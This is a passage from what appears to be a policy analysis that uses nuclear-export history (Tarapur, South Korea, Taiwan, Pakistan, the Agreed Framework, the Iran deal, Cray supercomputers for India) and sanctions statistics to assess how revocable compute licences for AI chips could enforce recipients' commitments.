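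The threat to withhold the credits was more believable than a threat to withhold fuel would have been. The loan had not yet gone through, so officials could withhold it without breaking a contract. Congressional committees had also warned that they would probably refuse the money if South Korea kept the plant. If the administration and Congress each had an independent 50% chance of blocking the loan, q would be 75%, because either could block it alone. At Tarapur, stopping a shipment required both chambers of Congress, so the same odds for each chamber would give only 25%.

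The United States could not withhold the credits without also hurting an American company. In a letter quoted by Multinational Monitor (1982), the president of Westinghouse thanked the US Export-Import Bank for encouraging South Korea to choose the company for its first large reactor. Still, the loss of a future Westinghouse sale was minor compared with the danger of a nuclear arms race in Korea.

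Accounts differ on how openly the Americans threatened the alliance. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, reports that US officials threatened to withdraw troops, and Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA and the Bomb* describes a threat to rupture the security alliance. The November memo excluded such threats, but its draft script for the American ambassador still contained a clear warning to Park that South Korean plutonium production "could seriously affect our political and security relationships".

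South Korea could no longer count on France, the obvious substitute supplier. France's representative at the IAEA had said that there was little money in reprocessing plants, and that France would accept cancellation if somebody covered the French company's costs. Canada, meanwhile, held back its reactor sale. South Korea gave way around the end of 1975. According to Yoon (2008), it announced that it was postponing the plant indefinitely and signed the Canadian reactor agreement on 26 January 1976. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* recounts that Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

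South Korea faced so many pressures at once that nobody can say how much the $249 million contributed. The State Department's science bureau doubted how hard the United States could legitimately press, because a small reprocessing plant was compatible with the treaty South Korea had just joined. As with India, the United States demanded more than the recipient had promised.

### Taiwan: promises under inspection

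Declassified cables in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) show that Taiwan repeatedly gave in to pressure but continued to worry inspectors. In September 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo's government promised to stop all activities related to reprocessing. Within months American officials found that Taiwan's nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. Inspectors also discovered a concealed exit from the fuel pond of a Canadian-built research reactor, through which staff could have removed used fuel.

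The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States and end any activity that the Americans judged useful for a bomb. Chiang accepted in April 1977, and Taiwan also closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium. The following year an American team found signs of secret work on uranium enrichment. Chiang gave a new assurance, and complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

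Taiwan tolerated it because it depended on the United States for protection against China. That protection weakened when Washington recognised Beijing in January 1979 and the mutual defence treaty approached its end. That month, a senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium for building nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Others at the meeting strongly disagreed.

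In January 1988 the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute, whom the CIA had recruited, disappeared with his family. American officials visited the institute soon afterwards and found a shielded facility for handling radioactive material that broke the earlier understandings. They made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the reactor. Regular inspections and Taiwan's dependence on the United States had not prevented a second attempt, though they probably helped to stop it before Taiwan had separated any plutonium.

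### Brazil and Pakistan: where the levers failed

The United States tried to influence Brazil through West Germany, a rival supplier. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil between two and eight reactors, worth $2–8 billion, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil had previously asked the United States for enrichment technology without success. A threat to withhold American fuel was unlikely to sway Brazil, because it was buying the means to make its own.

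The remaining option was to put pressure on West Germany, an ally the United States needed in Europe. Cleary found that Kissinger and President Ford did not raise the sale in their top-level meetings with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. They obtained IAEA safeguards on the technology and German involvement in managing the enrichment project. Carter pressed harder, but in April 1977 the German government confirmed the deal. Two months later it announced that it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants, but this did not affect the deal with Brazil.

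The German enrichment method performed badly, and Brazil ran short of money. Brazil then mastered enrichment through a separate, secret programme. Safeguards on the imported technology could not reveal what Brazilian engineers were doing elsewhere.

Pakistan's leaders wanted a bomb more than anything the United States was prepared to withhold. Their country had lost a war and its eastern half in 1971, and India's nuclear test in 1974 gave them another reason to want one. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said in 1965 that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to match an Indian bomb. In the compliance condition, g was therefore very large.

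In 1976 the United States offered Pakistan 100 A-7 fighter aircraft if it gave up a French reprocessing plant. Bhutto refused. Kissinger observed that so few American arms had reached Pakistan since an earlier embargo that refusing to sell more would change little. He kept other military aid going partly so that the United States would have something to withhold later. Pakistan also had good reason to doubt promises of more arms, because the United States had stopped sales during Pakistan's 1965 war with India.

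The Carter administration ended development aid to Pakistan by September 1977, and France cancelled the reprocessing plant in 1978. American analysts thought this had sharply reduced the chance of a Pakistani bomb. But Abdul Qadeer Khan was already leading a separate effort to enrich uranium, and when the evidence of this became strong enough, the United States cut off aid again under another law.

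Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan's help. In January 1980 it offered Pakistan $400 million in military and economic aid, which Pakistan turned down as too small. The Reagan administration put together a larger package, and Congress wrote an exception into the law so that Pakistan could receive it despite the same breach, because the United States now had much more to lose by punishing Pakistan.

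### Scoring the five cases

The table rates each case on the terms of the compliance condition. The ratings are rough judgements based on the records above, and historians could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Case | Main lever | Detection | Willingness to revoke | Value of access | Assurance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Reactor fuel | High: public test | Low, then softened by France | Low: fuel in store, other suppliers | Weak: 1978 law changed the terms | Refused full-scope safeguards |
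| South Korea | Reactor credits, alliance | High: France confirmed the sale | High | Very high | Fair: fuel contracts left alone | Gave up the French plant |
| Taiwan | Alliance, nuclear cooperation | High, after repeated inspections | High | Very high | Weaker after 1979 | Yielded, then tried again |
| Brazil | Pressure on West Germany | High for the sale, low for secret work | Low | Low: German technology instead | Weak | Accepted safeguards, then enriched in secret |
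| Pakistan | Arms and aid | High for the plant, slower for enrichment | Uneven, then very low | Low beside a bomb | Weak: earlier embargo | Lost the plant, enriched anyway |

South Korea and Taiwan, the two recipients that yielded, depended on the United States for their survival, which gave it more leverage than any fuel contract could. They also faced suppliers who acted together. China does not depend on an American alliance, so a compute licence offered to it would have to rely on the value of the chips alone. The Korean and Taiwanese cases are more relevant to smaller partners that want both American chips and American protection.

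Tarapur shows that needing a supplier's fuel doesn't necessarily make a customer accept the supplier's terms. It also shows how a threat can fail, since stopping the fuel would have released India from its obligations. But the five cases can't show how much each factor matters, because the factors occurred together. South Korea and Taiwan had more to lose than the others and also faced a more determined supplier, so we can't tell which of these made them yield.

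The selection of cases is also skewed, because these countries attracted American pressure by already pursuing sensitive technology. A government that never started, because it feared losing its fuel, would leave no record of American pressure. The verdict also depends on the date, since Taiwan looks like a success in 1977 and much less of one in January 1988. Historians know the American side far better than the South Korean side, and still don't know what became of Park's papers after his assassination in 1979. Statistical studies of sanctions can at least compare more countries.

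### The closed order book and the loss of leverage

American fuel leverage was already shrinking when Congress wrote it into law. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium. Sarkar describes this as a commercial decision rather than a punishment, but it affected customers in much the same way, because governments that had built their reactors around American fuel could no longer be sure of getting it. These governments had broken no commitment, so the episode raised e, their chance of losing access despite complying.

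The American decision gave France and West Germany another reason to master the whole fuel cycle and sell it abroad. Europe was already planning its own enrichment plants. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up the enrichment company Urenco at the start of the decade, and France had launched a second consortium, Eurodif, in 1973.

Sarkar reports that France's share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% in 1965–69 to 18% in 1975–79, and West Germany's from 7.5% to 20%. Their combined share rose from 13% to 38%. The fuel decision can't explain all of this growth. Oil prices had jumped in 1973, demand at home was weak, and both countries were willing to sell technology that the United States withheld. A CIA report concluded that Brazil chose West Germany mainly because it would provide an enrichment plant.

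The Pulitzer Center has published the argument that strict American terms were partly to blame, because customers could go to suppliers with looser ones. This is partly right, but most of the French and German gains came too early for the 1978 law to explain them. Looser American terms would also have given up some of the conditions that made the leverage worth having. A supplier can insist on strict terms without losing customers only if its product is better or its rivals agree to insist on the same terms.

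The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975, was an attempt at such an agreement. It brought in France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sarkar finds that the United States had more success with France than with West Germany, to which it had little to offer in return. Both governments accepted the group's guidelines, then interpreted them in ways that somewhat favoured their own companies.

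Russia and China now account for the vast majority of planned reactors, according to Helmeci and Goldman. Nakano concludes in *The Changing Geopolitics of Nuclear Energy* that nuclear sales tie supplier and customer together for decades but may still be a poor tool of foreign policy. American chip companies are in a stronger position today than American reactor builders were by 1980. But the United States had also dominated enrichment, and its customers started looking for alternatives before it had refused any shipment to punish a breach.

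## Nuclear and technology deals released in stages

When American officials held back fuel from India and credits from South Korea, they were trying to change deals already under way. Later negotiators more often set out the exchange in advance. In a staged deal, the supplier releases one instalment, then waits for the recipient to do its part before releasing the next. The United States has since tried this with chips for the Gulf states, but four older deals have had longer to succeed or fail.

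### Why small steps help, and the trouble with the last one

Suppose, with invented figures, that a recipient gains 100 from a deal and loses 60 by keeping its side. If the supplier hands everything over first, the recipient can break its commitments, keep the 100 and avoid losing the 60. Only damage to its reputation might stop it, and that damage would have to be at least 60.

If the deal is split into ten equal steps, the recipient gains 10 and gives up 6 at each. Cheating at the first step would save it 6 but lose it a net gain of 4 on each of the nine remaining steps, or 36 in total. It therefore has reason to comply until the ninth step, when cheating would save 6 and lose only 4. At the tenth, it would lose nothing by cheating, so by backward induction the deal never starts. A reputation worth 6 to the recipient would prevent this, because losing it would offset the gain from cheating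 at the final step. Splitting the deal therefore reduces the reputation required from 60 to 6.

Making each step smaller than the last further reduces the reputation needed. If each step is 60% of the size of the one before, the first covers 40% of the deal, the second 24% and the third 14.4%. A recipient that cheats at the first step saves 24. If the steps went on forever, it would also lose a net 24 from the later ones, and the saving and loss would be equal at every later step too. If the two sides stop after ten steps, they have exchanged more than 99% of the total, and a reputation worth about 0.24 is enough.

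Negotiators can rarely divide concessions into such small steps. Oil is useful in almost any quantity, but a half-built reactor generates no electricity. Some steps are also easier to undo than others. A country that shuts down a reactor in exchange for oil can restart it later, but the supplier can't recover oil that has been burnt. If the deal stops halfway, the side whose steps are easier to reverse has the advantage.

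In the compliance condition, g ≤ p × q × V, V for a staged deal is the value of the remaining steps, discounted for delay and uncertainty. A large final benefit keeps V high until the recipient gets it. Chips suit staging better than most goods because each new generation adds another step, at least until the buyer can make good chips at home.

### North Korea: oil every year, reactors at the end

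The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. American intelligence had concluded that North Korea had probably already made at least one nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). North Korea promised to freeze its existing nuclear facilities, eventually dismantle them, and comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, it would get two light-water reactors, and fuel oil until they were ready, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The two governments would also work towards normal political and economic relations.

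The oil was to come in instalments, with 50,000 tons due in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year from 1996 until the first reactor was finished. If deliveries stayed on schedule, the total would reach about 3 million tons by the end of 2001. Both sides left their biggest concessions until last. The reactors, with a combined capacity of 2,000 megawatts, were to follow later, the first in 2003. North Korea had to satisfy IAEA inspectors about its past nuclear work before receiving the reactors' key nuclear components, and it would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new ones were complete.

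KEDO, a consortium founded in March 1995, was responsible for financing and supplying the reactors and delivering the oil (NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*). The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*, from the Congress of 1997–98, opened by reporting that KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on oil deliveries, and that North Korea was accusing the United States of failing to honour its core commitments. The American side had complaints too, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) mentions reports that North Korea had diverted some of the oil and resold it abroad.

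The administration had to secure funding for the oil every year, and the annual cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million. Partly because of that cost, the Clinton administration reportedly considered replacing one of the two reactors with a conventional power station (Congressional Research Service, 2001). By June 2002, most estimates put completion of the reactors well beyond 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). However, the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* gives 2008 as the earliest likely date for the first reactor.

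Delay of this kind weakens a deal even if nobody cheats. Suppose the reactors were worth 100 on delivery and North Korea discounted the future at 10% a year. In 1995, with eight years to wait, they were worth 47. On the original schedule, their value would have risen to 91 by 2002, giving North Korea far more to lose. With delivery delayed until 2010, they were still worth only 47 in 2002, and a 50% chance that they would never arrive would reduce that to 23.

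In October 2002 the US government disclosed that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium. KEDO suspended oil deliveries in November. On 12 December North Korea said it would restart the frozen facilities. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and on 10 January 2003 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That spring in Beijing it reportedly admitted to having nuclear weapons and said it had nearly finished extracting enough plutonium from used fuel for five or six more (Congressional Research Service, 2003). It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

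The used fuel had stayed in North Korea throughout, much as Tarapur's had stayed in India. KEDO had less leverage than North Korea but acted first, stopping oil shipments worth about $100 million a year. This gave North Korea an occasion to end the freeze that had kept the plutonium in the used fuel out of bombs.

There are two readings of the collapse. The first is that North Korea breached the deal by taking the oil while working on a second route to a bomb. The freeze covered plutonium plants, but the Agreed Framework also committed North Korea to an earlier declaration with South Korea in which both had renounced enrichment. A secret enrichment programme was therefore hard to reconcile with the deal.

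On the second reading, American politics had already undermined the deal. Oil deliveries were late, the reactors were at least five years behind schedule, and in January 2002, while the agreement was still in force, President Bush included North Korea in an "axis of evil". Enrichment would then have been insurance against a supplier that might never deliver. North Korea had been complaining about American performance for at least four years before the disclosure, so it did not invent the grievance as an excuse.

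North Korea's enrichment could have been both a hedge and a breach. Nobody outside its government knows whether it would have pursued enrichment if the reactors had been on time. The breach ended the deal, but by then the supplier's delays had left North Korea with less to lose from being caught. The deal still stopped plutonium production at the declared sites for eight years, a large gain in return for heating oil.

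### Iran: a penalty that no ally could veto

During negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran feared that it would dismantle equipment and get little in return, while Western governments feared that Russia or China would block any penalty if Iran cheated. Under the deal, Iran limited its enrichment and admitted inspectors. The United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. The remaining UN restrictions were due to end in stages by 18 October 2025.

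UN Security Council Resolution 2231 set out the penalty, known as "snapback". If a participant believed Iran was in serious breach, it could notify the Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single Western government could bring the sanctions back. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* describes snapback as a process that nobody could block. Snapback is the closest diplomatic equivalent to a licence that lapses unless everyone agrees to renew it, and it pushed q close to one.

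Snapback did not protect Iran if the other side abandoned the deal. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Iran's main remedy was to stop complying as well. It began to expand its programme after about a year of fruitless talks (Nuclear Engineering International). It eventually enriched uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% that DW says is needed to produce energy and close to the 90% normally used in weapons.

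The earlier formula with wrongful loss of access, g ≤ (p × q − e) × V, helps show the imbalance. With p at 0.8 and V at 100, a supplier that always revokes access after detecting a breach (q = 1) and never cuts off a compliant recipient (e = 0) deters breaches worth up to 80. If the recipient thinks the supplier's next election has an even chance of ending the deal regardless of compliance, e is 0.5 and the limit falls to 30. A supplier that revoked access after only half of detected breaches (q = 0.5), but never without cause, would deter more, up to 40.

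The theory of staging supports one argument made by American critics of the deal. They worried about the last step, when the main limits on enrichment would have ended after 10 to 15 years, leaving Iran with a recovered economy and an industrial programme. But by leaving in 2018, the United States gave up the remaining years of restraint without obtaining a longer deal.

The snapback power also had an end date. The United States tried to use it in 2020, after leaving the deal, but the UN Secretariat declined to act, citing divisions in the Council. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors had been shut out of those sites since. On 28 August, 51 days before the power was due to expire, France, Germany and Britain triggered the 30-day countdown while offering to discuss an extension, but no agreement followed. *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions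 on Iran* (AKP, 2025) quotes the UN's notice that all the provisions of six earlier resolutions applied again from 27 September, New York time. These provisions include an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment, asset freezes and limits on nuclear and missile trade (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

Snapback worked as designed but changed little. American sanctions had been back for seven years, so Iran had already lost much of what the UN could take away, and V was low by the time q reached one. On 9 September, Iran had agreed with the IAEA on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. It later declared the agreement void, and formally ended it after a critical vote by the agency's board (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Snapback may have contributed to the agreement's collapse, but the bombing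 had already closed the sites three months before snapback.

Governments disagree about who broke the deal. The Europeans called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate". China told the Security Council that the crisis stemmed from the American withdrawal, which had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits (United Nations). Iran also disputes the legal effect of snapback, arguing that the European notice was invalid and that the UN's refusal in 2020 set a precedent (Iran International, *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*). The order of events supports China's account of the first cause, since the United States left while Iran was still complying. But Iran could have reduced its compliance without making material so close to weapons grade, and the Europeans had reason to treat that as a separate breach.

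The same distrust has since hindered a second staged deal. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and in June Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum brokered by Pakistan. It called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). Waivers are easy to revoke, which preserves American leverage, but Iran had already seen how quickly sanctions relief could end. The two sides did not reach a full settlement in the 60 days the memorandum allowed. On 5 December Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran would return to talks if Washington accepted its conditions, and he has repeatedly named lack of trust as an obstacle (Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026)).

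Meanwhile p has collapsed. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but four Western governments say the agency lost track of Iran's stock a year and a half ago, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November that it couldn't discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. A supplier most needs inspections when relations are bad, so it can't rely on an inspection right that depends on good relations.

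### India: how much fuel is a reserve?

After American fuel supplies to India's Tarapur nuclear power station stopped, France, China and Russia supplied it in turn. When India negotiated its 2008 nuclear agreement with the United States, it openly sought protection against another cut-off.

The United States and India carried out their nuclear deal in alternating steps over nearly five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. President Bush offered civil nuclear trade in July 2005. In March 2006 India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards by 2014, keeping the other eight and its military plants outside. That December Congress let the president waive the laws that barred such trade. In August 2008 the IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement, and in September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India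 from its rule on full-scope safeguards. Congress approved the deal in October, and it took effect on 6 December 2008. The United States could not issue export licences until President Obama signed a certification about India's safeguards in February 2010.

India also carried out its side of the deal in stages. Anil Kakodkar, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission, said that India would classify a facility as civilian only if the facility benefited from full nuclear cooperation.

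The United States gave India four assurances about nuclear fuel. It would write fuel supply commitments into the agreement itself, help India negotiate a supply arrangement with the IAEA, and support "a strategic reserve of nuclear fuel" against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supply still failed, it would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore it.

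The two governments then read these words differently. India's former foreign secretary, Shyam Saran, said in 2008 that India was entitled to a reserve that would last as long as its reactors. A spokesperson for India's ruling Congress Party said that such a reserve would keep the reactors running even if other countries cut India off for testing a bomb. The US Congress had passed a law in 2006 to prevent that. The law said a reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", and told the government to discourage other suppliers from supplying India if the United States stopped its own exports. President Bush called the assurances political commitments that were not legally binding. The State Department added that they covered only disruptions that were not India's fault.

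This looks like a dispute over whether V would be zero. In the earlier formula, V = v × (H − T), where H is the time needed to find a replacement and T is how long the reserves last. Suppose India would need five years to find new suppliers. A three-year reserve would leave it short for two years. A five-year reserve would cover the whole search, so a forty-year reserve would add nothing. Washington could therefore win the argument over "lifetime" and still lose its leverage if a reserve of ordinary size lasted until India found new suppliers. The search for a replacement supplier for Tarapur had taken 29 months.

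On paper, the United States could end the agreement on a year's notice, stop cooperating during that year, and demand the return of its material. But it had to give notice of the demand before the year ended, and it would need India's help to remove fuel from Indian reactors. The agreement also required consultations that took account of any "changed security environment". India could therefore argue that a Pakistani or Chinese test had justified its own test, which would delay a cut-off but not legally prevent it.

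India had a counter-threat, because the preamble to its agreement with the IAEA lets it take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. Kakodkar described these as "unspecified sovereign actions". Critics feared that India might withdraw reactors from inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, replied that the agreement's specific rules on termination took precedence over the preamble.

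Other suppliers mattered more than this wording. Once the Nuclear Suppliers Group had granted the exemption, each member could decide whether to sell to India, and they would need consensus to cut off supply collectively. The French company AREVA delivered 300 tons of uranium. Kazakhstan signed a six-year supply arrangement, and Russia agreed to keep supplying fuel even if its own agreement with India ended. American companies had not started trading by June 2012 because they were worried by an Indian law that could make reactor suppliers liable for accidents. The United States had used its influence to open the market but had no deliveries of its own to withhold.

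The agreement did not collapse because of a breach, and India did not test another weapon in the years that followed, though it also had reasons for restraint unrelated to uranium. The deal gave India an effective incentive to accept safeguards on more reactors, but it was a weak deterrent against a future test because its most valuable instalment, the exemption, came all at once and Washington could not revoke it alone.

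### Supercomputers under guard

India also provides the closest precedent for a compute licence with conditions on use. In the mid-1980s it wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the weather. The machine could also help design nuclear weapons, so the US government offered a smaller one. In November 1987 a minister told the upper house of India's parliament that it had agreed to release a Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24 (Rajya Sabha (1987)). He said that the two machines had identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs. The two governments would consult regularly so that exports kept up with advancing technology and India's growing capability.

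This deal was staged by capacity, with the smaller machine first and perhaps a larger one later. Martin and Raghuram recount in *Fray over Cray* that the Cray went to the weather forecasting centre in New Delhi under strict conditions and stayed under direct American security until 1994. Guards at the machine could watch its use far more closely than any customs officer could, so p was probably high. This was feasible because there was only one machine, in one building. A modern recipient might have a hundred thousand chips, and its supplier would have to rely on the hardware or remote monitoring instead of guards.

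The next stage failed before India could have breached its terms. Cray Research built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the two sides spent two years arguing over how to control its use. India gave up in December 1992. Three months later, according to a newspaper article by Stuart Auerbach reprinted by Cray History, the machine was on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where the company was using it to test spare parts.

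By then India had an alternative. It had launched a national supercomputer programme in 1987. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, says the main motives included the delays over the first Cray and confidence that Indian engineers could do the work. A new state body, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), delivered its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work, or about a hundred people for three years. H was therefore roughly four years from the decision to build, and it ended before the argument about Bangalore did.

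C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* says that the United States denied the sale. This is accurate for the larger machine India couldn't get, but it omits the Cray in New Delhi. The omission matters if PARAM is used as proof that refusing technology creates a competitor, because India started building after a slow, partial approval. Even a supplier that intends to deliver can prompt the buyer to seek a substitute if it takes years to settle the conditions.

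American machines still had value in India after it developed PARAM. C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by 1996, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. That year Cray returned to India with much more advanced models after Washington relaxed its controls, and local developers worried about the competition. Defenders of the controls could argue that a slower, home-made computer was a better result than selling India a Cray. That holds if the aim was delay, but not if the supplier wanted to keep supervising how India used its computers, because PARAMs had no American guards.

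### The four deals compared

The supplier's politics did damage in three of the four cases, through late funding in North Korea, a change of president in the Iran deal, and indecision over the second Cray. The recipient's breach was arguably the main cause of the damage only in North Korea, where the supplier was also years behind schedule. These four cases can't show how often this happens, because they were chosen for their fame and negotiators remember a spectacular collapse better than a delivery schedule that both sides kept.

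| Deal | Steps | Reversibility | Reserves or substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Freeze first, oil yearly, reactors and dismantling last | Oil gone once burnt; freeze quickly undone | Used fuel containing plutonium; secret enrichment | Ended by breach, after long supplier delays |
| Iran, 2015 | Limits and inspections for sanctions relief, UN restrictions ending by 2025 | Relief easily withdrawn; enrichment rebuilt over several years | Enrichment skills, later a stock of 60% uranium | Supplier left first, recipient then breached |
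| India, 2008 | Safeguards on 14 reactors, then exemption and trade | Exemption hard to withdraw without consensus | Fuel reserve of disputed size; several other suppliers | Took effect, but other suppliers weakened US leverage |
| Supercomputers for India, from 1987 | Smaller guarded machine, larger one to follow | Later machines easily withheld | PARAM, from 1991 | Second sale failed over supplier's conditions; India substituted |

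## What statistical studies of sanctions find

Statistical studies can compare hundreds of cases instead of a few famous ones, but they too tend to miss the threats that worked, because nobody sanctions a state that keeps its commitment.

Studies that count only imposed sanctions can understate how well sanctions work, because the states under sanctions are mostly those that expected the penalty and went ahead anyway. Political scientists call this a selection effect. In a hypothetical case, 100 states would each break a commitment if they faced no penalty. The threat of sanctions deters 80 of them. The supplier punishes the 20 that go ahead, and 4 of those back down. A study of only the imposed sanctions would show a 20% success rate, although the policy prevented or reversed 84 breaches.

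A stronger threat can lower the measured success rate of sanctions. If it deters 95 of 100 states from a breach, the other 5 are probably the most determined. If none of them gives in when sanctioned, the measured success rate is zero even though the threat prevented 95 breaches.

Counting all 80 well-behaved states as deterred could overcorrect, because some may never have been tempted to cheat, and real data don't show which. If 60 of them would have kept their commitments anyway, the threat deterred only 20, and the policy worked on 24 of the 40 states that were tempted, or 60%. To measure deterrence, a researcher has to estimate which states would otherwise have cheated.

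### Nuclear programmes that never began

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The study covers countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and uses a new dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made such sanctions much more likely. Miller found that states that depended heavily on the United States, and so had most to lose, became less likely to start a weapons programme after that change, as expected if the threat worked.

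The compliance condition, g ≤ p × q × V, predicts this pattern. Dependence on the United States raises V and the new laws raised q, but because q and V are multiplied, a high value of one deters little when the other is low.

According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Sanctions against programmes already under way mostly failed. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's later book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), takes from it that such sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or 14%. Miller expects a low success rate because a state that starts a programme despite a credible threat of sanctions has usually decided that it can withstand them.

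The exceptions should be states that misjudged the threat. South Korea and Taiwan began their nuclear programmes before the American laws existed, so the pressure came as a surprise. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), concludes from case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. A supplier that wants its compute licence to deter breaches should therefore make clear from the start that it is willing to revoke it, even though it would then have few successful revocations to cite.

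Dependence in Miller's book includes trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. Troops may also make a state feel safer and so want a bomb less, which would lower g rather than raise V. But the United States protected many of these states before the 1970s too, so protection alone doesn't easily explain why the pattern changed.

Other changes in the same decade are harder to rule out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls a few years later. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty's influence. Miller finds a similar pattern after accounting for which states had ratified the treaty, which weakens this objection, but the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of suppliers and of states that had not joined. The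 result also depends on a small number of events, because so few new programmes began after 1980.

Miller has since put more weight on assurance. Miller's 2019 commentary for the Center for a New American Security, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that a threat deters only governments that think they will avoid punishment if they show restraint. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but stayed under heavy sanctions. Libya gave up its own in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. Each episode raised e, the risk of punishment despite compliance.

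In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics studied only states that were already seeking nuclear weapons, between 1945 and 2012. Lasting commitments to cooperate were most strongly associated with states scaling back their programmes, while coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding them up. Petrovics suggests that a threat signals hostility, which gives the target another reason to want a deterrent. Selection may explain some of the difference, since governments tend to offer cooperation to states they expect to respond and to coerce the difficult ones. The analysis accounts for other known influences on nuclear programmes, but it can't fully capture how determined a government was.

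### Threats and imposed sanctions

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset includes threats that governments never carried out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a case as beginning when one or more states (the senders) threaten or impose limits on economic relations to change another state's policy. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the dataset's 1,412 cases and only made threats in the other 567.

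If negotiated settlements count as successes, there were 576 successes, 262 of which came before the sender had imposed any sanctions. A study limited to imposed sanctions would therefore miss 45% of the successes.

The 262 early successes are 46% of the threat-only cases, whereas imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 of 845 cases, or 37%. This doesn't show that threats work better, because a case counts as imposed when the target ignores a threat and the sender acts on it, which adds a stubborn target to the imposed group.

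These figures also give a very rough estimate of q. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 (73%) of the 1,150 cases left after excluding the 262 threats that succeeded. The real chance that a sender responds to an offence is probably lower, because the dataset omits offences that governments ignored altogether.

TIES also leaves out the successes of standing threats, which are the kind a compute licence would make. For example, US laws threaten sanctions against any state that tests a nuclear device or sponsors terrorism. Morgan and colleagues record a case under such a law only when a state violates it, because counting every law-abiding state as a success would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. This rule is sensible, but it would also exclude the years in which a licence deterred violations. Most threats in TIES instead demand that a target stop something it is already doing, which is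 generally harder to achieve than deterrence.

The data are more useful for comparing one threat with another. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, which takes its cost estimates from TIES, finds that threats work much better when the sanctions would cost the target more, as V in the compliance condition implies. In cases where Morgan and colleagues know the outcome, targets gave in at least partly to 51% of multilateral efforts but only 31% of unilateral ones. Part of that gap may arise because coalitions form most easily around demands that many states, perhaps including the target, find reasonable.

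### What counts as success

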